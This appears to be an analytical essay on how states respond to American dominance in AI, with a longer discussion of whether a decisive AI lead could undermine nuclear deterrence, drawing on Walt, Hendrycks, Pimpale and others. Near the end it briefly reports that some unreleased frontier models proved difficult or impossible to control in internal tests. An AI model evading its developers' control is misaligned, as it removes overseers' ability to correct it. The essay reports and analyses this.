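### Reactions to American threats

In his article of 23 January 2026, published during the dispute over Greenland, Walt explained why most major states had not balanced against the United States before. The country was far from Europe and Asia and wanted no territory there. After the Cold War, its allies stayed with it partly out of habit and partly as insurance against an uncertain future. They also thought American protection was a good deal, and the United States directed its worst behaviour at other states.

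Walt believes President Trump has removed much of this reassurance. He cites Trump's claims on Canada, Greenland and Panama, his tariffs, his threat of force against Denmark and his use of force against more than half a dozen countries. His list does not include AI or cloud services. Canada, Greenland and Panama are all in the Americas, so even this change in American behaviour has been most dangerous to places close to the United States.

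Allied leaders at first tried to placate Trump with flattery, gifts and small concessions. Walt names the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, the South Korean president, Lee Jae-myung, and the head of NATO, Mark Rutte. This is a mild form of bandwagoning, because they responded to pressure by moving closer to the state that applied it. Walt thinks this approach failed because a leader who treats every agreement as open to renegotiation will see a concession as a reason to ask for more.

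Walt finds a more promising example of the balancing his theory predicts in the conduct of Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney. On 16 January Carney announced a "new strategic partnership" with China. Four days later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he urged countries caught between the great powers to combine instead of competing for favour. A column in the Taipei Times (2026) also uses Walt's theory to explain why states might replace trade with the United States, form coalitions for particular purposes or even create new military alliances.

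By then, these governments had mostly hedged. Canada sought other customers and suppliers, but it stayed in NATO and kept defending North American airspace with the United States. A partnership with Beijing would become balancing if Canada accepted Chinese military help or promised to support China in a dispute with Washington. Walt acknowledges that opposing the United States hurts the countries that do it and that enough partners are hard to find, which is a good reason to expect governments to stop at hedging.

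The nearest thing to military balancing was over land, and no government sent troops anywhere because of an AI model. In January 2026, several European NATO members sent small groups of soldiers to Greenland at Denmark's invitation, officially to prepare joint exercises. A few dozen soldiers could not have stopped an American invasion, but they would have forced the United States to confront several allies instead of one. If their governments wanted to discourage a seizure of the island, this was balancing on a tiny scale.

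### Reactions to American control of AI

An American order cut off two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026, three days before the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in the French town of Évian. The group has no formal powers, so its members could only coordinate their responses. They mainly asked for better access to American AI, rather than condemning the order or announcing a joint rival.

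*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that the scheme would cover only a limited number of partners. *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (Sunniva Rose, 2026) reports that the leaders also took the idea to the heads of the AI companies, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the French president. The summit ended with a joint promise to cooperate more closely on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (B.T., 2026). The president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, said that Europe and the United States had to be strong partners in AI.

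This request is closer to bandwagoning with the United States than to hedging. The scheme would make a sudden cut-off less likely, but its members would use American models more and would have to keep Washington's trust to stay in it. A government that no longer saw the United States as reliable would be accepting more dependence in exchange for better treatment. Bandwagoning would be too strong a word if the government still saw the United States as a friend, because the request would then be ordinary cooperation between allies.

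The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* notes that G7 countries could also use the models to build better cyber defences against rivals such as China, a purpose that has little to do with fear of Washington. In that respect the scheme resembles the alliances that great powers used to make with a leading sea power when they feared another state more.

In late June, weeks after the cut-off, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build a Western supply chain for AI that relies less on Chinese minerals. Reiners reports that France had blocked the decision until the EU received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls on chips. Copying those controls could have restricted ASML's sales of chipmaking machines.

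By joining the American-led group, the EU was balancing against China, because the members want to end China's control over minerals they need. The EU also aligned itself with the United States, but it hedged. It joined without getting the guaranteed access to American chips and models that it most wanted, which looks like bandwagoning, but it kept control over ASML's exports, which give Europe a chokepoint of its own.

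The EU and Canada were also planning a broad partnership in October 2026. According to Reiners, they hoped to strengthen their bargaining position and explore alternatives to American AI. This is hedging, since both would depend less on the United States while remaining its allies. They would be balancing if they agreed to retaliate together, for example by withholding ASML's machines or closing their markets to American cloud companies, whenever Washington cut off either of them.

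American officials have given Europe little reason not to hedge. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, dismissed Europe's pursuit of greater technological independence as backward and counterproductive. Reiners objects that Helberg ignored Europe's reasons for pursuing it. European governments could switch to Chinese open-weight models, but they distrust China too. In October, French and German leaders were pushing for new powers to close whole European markets to Chinese goods. European governments therefore have good reasons to hedge against both the United States and China, and no obvious reason to join one against the other's AI.

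### Why a hostile neighbour discourages balancing

A state's neighbours affect how it responds to a powerful state far away. Frendem (2016), in *Great Power Politics in Multipolar Systems*, argues that most theories wrongly assume that a state faces only one serious threat. In his theory, great powers worry both about a state that might come to dominate all the others (a potential hegemon) and about neighbours that might take some of their land or influence. He tested the theory on European great powers between 1683 and 1913.

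Balancing against a potential hegemon makes a state more vulnerable to its neighbours. It uses up soldiers and money the state may need at its own border, and a neighbour can respond by allying with the hegemon. Bandwagoning protects the state from its neighbours but makes it easier for the hegemon to dominate everyone. Frendem therefore expects a state to balance if its neighbours are fairly harmless and the hegemon is dangerous, and to bandwagon if the reverse is true. When both are dangerous, he expects it to combine the two strategies.

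A similar choice arises over dependence on American AI, although the United States is not about to subjugate Europe. Suppose a country considers an attack by its neighbour ten times as harmful as a long cut-off of American digital services. Its expected harm is then ten times the chance of an attack plus the chance of a harmful cut-off. If it opposes the United States and builds its own services, a harmful cut-off becomes less likely, but the country loses some American protection.

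| Country and policy | Chance of attack | Chance of harmful cut-off | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile neighbour, stays aligned | 10% | 20% | 1.2 |
| Hostile neighbour, opposes the US | 25% | 10% | 2.6 |
| No hostile neighbour, stays aligned | 0.5% | 20% | 0.25 |
| No hostile neighbour, opposes the US | 1% | 10% | 0.2 |

The two countries depend equally on the distant AI leader, but only the one without a hostile neighbour gains from opposing it. That gain is small, and the cost of building its own services could easily cancel it out. The country with a hostile neighbour would gain from opposing the leader only if a cut-off were more than one and a half times as harmful as an attack.

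This helps explain why Poland can want more European self-reliance without treating Washington as an opponent. It also suggests that states have done so little to balance against American AI partly because Russia frightens Europeans and China frightens much of Asia. Denmark is in the hardest position, because it needs American help against Russia while the United States claims part of its kingdom. It has mixed its responses, as Frendem would predict, by inviting European soldiers to Greenland and remaining in NATO.

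## Would a decisive lead in AI expose every state equally?

A state can counter today's digital threats by patching its software, shooting down drones or finding another supplier. A much larger lead in AI might leave other states without such remedies. If one state's AI could disable any defence, find hidden nuclear weapons and outproduce every other economy, distance from that state would offer little protection.

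In Boulding's model, a large enough lead outweighs the effect of distance without removing it. The AI leader in the earlier example had a strength of 100 and could bring 20 units to a country 8,000 km away, or 95 to one 500 km away. If its strength rose to 1,000 and the loss per kilometre stayed the same, it would bring 920 units to the distant country and 995 to the near one, a difference of only 8%. If it instead lost a constant percentage per kilometre, it would still bring 200 units to the distant country, almost six times as many as that country's hostile neighbour.

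### The argument for a decisive lead

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Their subject was rivalry between great powers rather than geography, but their premises also provide the strongest case that distance will stop mattering.

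The first premise is that a small lead can grow quickly. Once AI can do AI research, each generation of models helps build the next, a process called an intelligence recursion. If progress became ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

The second is that this lead would produce wealth. AI agents could do the work of skilled employees, so a country could get more labour by buying chips. Its economy could then grow far beyond what its population would otherwise allow.

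The third is that superintelligence would produce new weapons, and Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could win any conflict below the nuclear level but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear retaliation. Its AI might detect submarines underwater, track road-mobile missile launchers, and run defences that shoot down any missiles that survived a first attack.

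The argument also holds only if the leading state controls its AI and is willing to use it against others. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a stronger claim about the military result. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argues that superintelligence would probably let a state destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them.

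Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to prevent this by sabotaging the AI projects of any state that approaches a monopoly, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking data centres. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds rather than on retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. If they are right, the United States and China would each treat the other as an urgent threat even though their capitals are about 11,000 km apart.

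### Could AI find every nuclear weapon?

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear weapons would continue to limit what even a far more advanced state could do. This limit depends on a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack.

Submarines are the hardest part of such a force to destroy. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are extremely quiet. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed a single one could lose dozens of cities.

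A defender doesn't need equally good AI to stay hidden. It can cover roads with netting, build decoy launchers or play recordings of submarines underwater. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are technically simple and not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly. The systems that detect attacks and transmit launch orders are more vulnerable. Even a successful attack on those systems might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry sealed instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed.

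How certain would an attacker have to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest gain, V, that would justify a nuclear first strike:

V = [I + (1 − π)D]/π

Here π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is a fixed cost. If the fixed cost is ignored, the strike makes sense only if its chance of success is above 91% when retaliation would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, and above 99% when it would be a hundred times as bad.

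Those figures are hard to meet when a rival has many weapons. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and the attacker's success against each launcher is independent of its success against the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Share of surviving missiles shot down | Chance that no missile gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 37% |
| 99% | 90% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 99% |

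In practice, the chances of destroying each launcher would not be independent, since one successful decoy could save many launchers and one new sensor could expose them all. The attacker also couldn't rehearse against the real targets. But an attacker may not insist on destroying every launcher. Winter-Levy notes that American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty, so the leading state might risk a less complete strike if it expected a war anyway.

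Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, offers the most detailed reply to the critics. He argues that the cost of countering nuclear forces, rather than physics, has protected them. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the rival's missile still costs $1 million, the defender gains the advantage. The state leading in AI could then afford tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, satellites that detect submar“wakes”, and underwater drones that follow submarines. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, even without better robots.

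A factor of ten looks optimistic given his own figures. At the two rocket companies he examined, research and administration account for roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a factor of ten, the cost of making and launching the rockets would also have to fall by about two thirds to four fifths. Some of that reduction is possible because suppliers' prices include engineering too. For example, a device that satellites use for orientation can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But people would still have to weld, fuel and launch the rockets.

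### How much time would other states have?

Rivals may catch up before a leader can exploit its advantage. In *Agentic AI and the Cyber Arms Race*, Oesch, Hutchins and colleagues (2025) expect the best AI to spread, as nuclear weapons did, and think smaller states could do a lot of damage with models that are good enough but not the best. The short lag between the best closed and open-weight models in 2026 supports their view. An intelligence recursion would weaken this objection, because a follower only months behind could still face weapons it had no time to counter.

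The leader would need time as well. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that armed forces have to test new technology, retrain people and change their plans, and that missile defences take years to build. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest that, to exploit AI, the American military might have to change important parts of how it operates. Rivals would see thousands of new satellites going up and could respond by building more missiles or putting their forces on higher alert.

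An AI leader could, however, suddenly improve the software that interprets existing satellite images, without building anything that others would notice. Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that this could create a dangerous period before rivals adapt, especially if AI advances within weeks or months. This possibility is the most convincing reply to the objection about delay, though a state that has found its rival's weapons still needs the means to destroy them all at once.

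### Protection would be unequal

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, it protects some countries much better than others. Nine states have nuclear weapons and can credibly threaten to use them when their survival is at stake. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk its own cities for Ukraine. They expect a country that loses the AI race to still be able to defend its territory but lose much of its influence over wars elsewhere.

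A state with subnuclear dominance would therefore be most dangerous to countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a dependable nuclear ally. Which of them it threatened first would depend on its aims. Even if China could defeat either country, a Chinese lead of this kind would probably worry the Philippines before Bolivia, because China has a territorial dispute with the Philippines.

Geography also affects how well a nuclear force can hide. Soviet submarines had to pass through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic, which helped the US Navy track them during parts of the Cold War. American submarines had direct access to two oceans. Distance affects warning time too. A missile takes up to half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China, but Pimpale estimates that one fired on a low path from a submarine could cover 2,000 km in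 ten minutes. A state that led in AI and tried to disarm a distant rival would still gain from having weapons near that rival.

With a full strategic monopoly, these differences would matter much less. Nuclear weapons would no longer protect their owners, and a distant country's safety would depend mainly on whether the leading state wanted to harm it. Economic superiority alone would not give a state that much power. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, according to Winter-Levy, but they have not been able to make North Korea give up its nuclear weapons.

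### Fear of models that outsiders can't see

Other governments can't reliably judge how close any state is to such a monopoly, because the strongest models are not public. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported on 24 November that both companies had internal models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. She also reported that some of these models had proved difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, which casts doubt on the premise that a leading state could simply use superintelligence.

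No public figure shows how large this gap is. Even when outsiders see a model's mathematical results, a foreign admiral can't infer from them whether the same model could find a submarine.

The gap between American and Chinese AI is just as hard to measure from outside. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind closed ones, but the estimate covered only models that companies had released or were about to release. If American companies had internal models six months ahead of their public ones and Chinese companies had no stronger unreleased models, the real gap would be ten to thirteen months. It would be smaller if Chinese companies also had stronger models they hadn't released.

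Nuclear tests were easier to detect than advances in AI. After the first Soviet test in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe that the Soviets had tested a bomb. The Modern War Institute at West Point, which recounts this episode, doubts that intelligence agencies will have anything equivalent for AI. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that needed comparatively little computing power.

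Secrecy can leave a government unafraid of a breakthrough it doesn't know about, or frightened enough to attack an ordinary data centre that it mistakes for a superintelligence project. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that expecting an overwhelming first-mover advantage is itself dangerous because it encourages an all-out race. They would instead make AI infrastructure more resilient and prepare defences against a rival's AI-enabled forces.

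A state with a decisive lead in AI has to give up some secrecy to coerce others. If it learns where a rival's submarines are, it can't threaten the rival with that knowledge without revealing it, and the rival may then change its patrols. It could exaggerate its abilities instead. Other governments would have to decide whether to believe it, and many would probably judge by how the leading state had treated them before.

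Mills reports that people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would leave foreign governments with even less evidence. Allies with access to the models or to trustworthy test results might worry less than rivals without that access, regardless of location.

### What nuclear missiles suggest about unlimited reach

Intercontinental missiles already expose nearly every country to destruction from far away, but people fear some of the countries that have them far more than others. Britain has roughly 225 nuclear warheads and France about 290. Their submarines could destroy Berlin, and Germany could not reliably stop them. Yet in February 2025, days before winning Germany's election, Friedrich Merz said he wanted to discuss with Britain and France whether their nuclear weapons could help protect Germany.

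The political scientist Alexander Wendt made the same point about the United States in *Constructing International Politics* (1995), writing that 500 British nuclear weapons were less threatening to it than five North Korean ones. If unlimited reach were enough to cause fear, the larger arsenal should have worried Americans more. The two cases differ in what Americans believe Britain and North Korea want.

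The years when only the United States had atomic bombs are a closer comparison, because Britain and France have never had a monopoly. The American monopoly reassured Western European governments, which allied with the United States rather than against it. They signed the treaty that created NATO in April 1949, almost five months before the first Soviet test. The monopoly alarmed the Soviet Union, which had much more reason to expect American hostility and hurried to build its own bomb.

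A state with a decisive lead in AI might depend less on its allies than the United States did in the early Cold War. American bombers needed bases in places such as Britain to reach many Soviet targets, which gave the host governments some influence. A state that could use AI to disarm its rivals from its own territory would not need a host government's permission.

Threats from a state with a decisive AI lead would also be easier to believe than nuclear threats. Nobody thinks Britain would destroy Copenhagen to win a dispute over fishing rights, because the punishment would be absurdly disproportionate. But a state with a decisive AI lead could read Denmark's negotiating position or shut down a port for a day. Allies who don't feel threatened by British missiles could therefore have good reason to worry about a friendly state that leads in AI, particularly if its government might change.

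Nuclear missiles can't hold territory, but superintelligence might let a state hold a foreign country with few soldiers if it could run surveillance and armed robots well enough. A distant state could then threaten the kind of conquest that today requires an army, though it would still have to get the robots there and keep them supplied.
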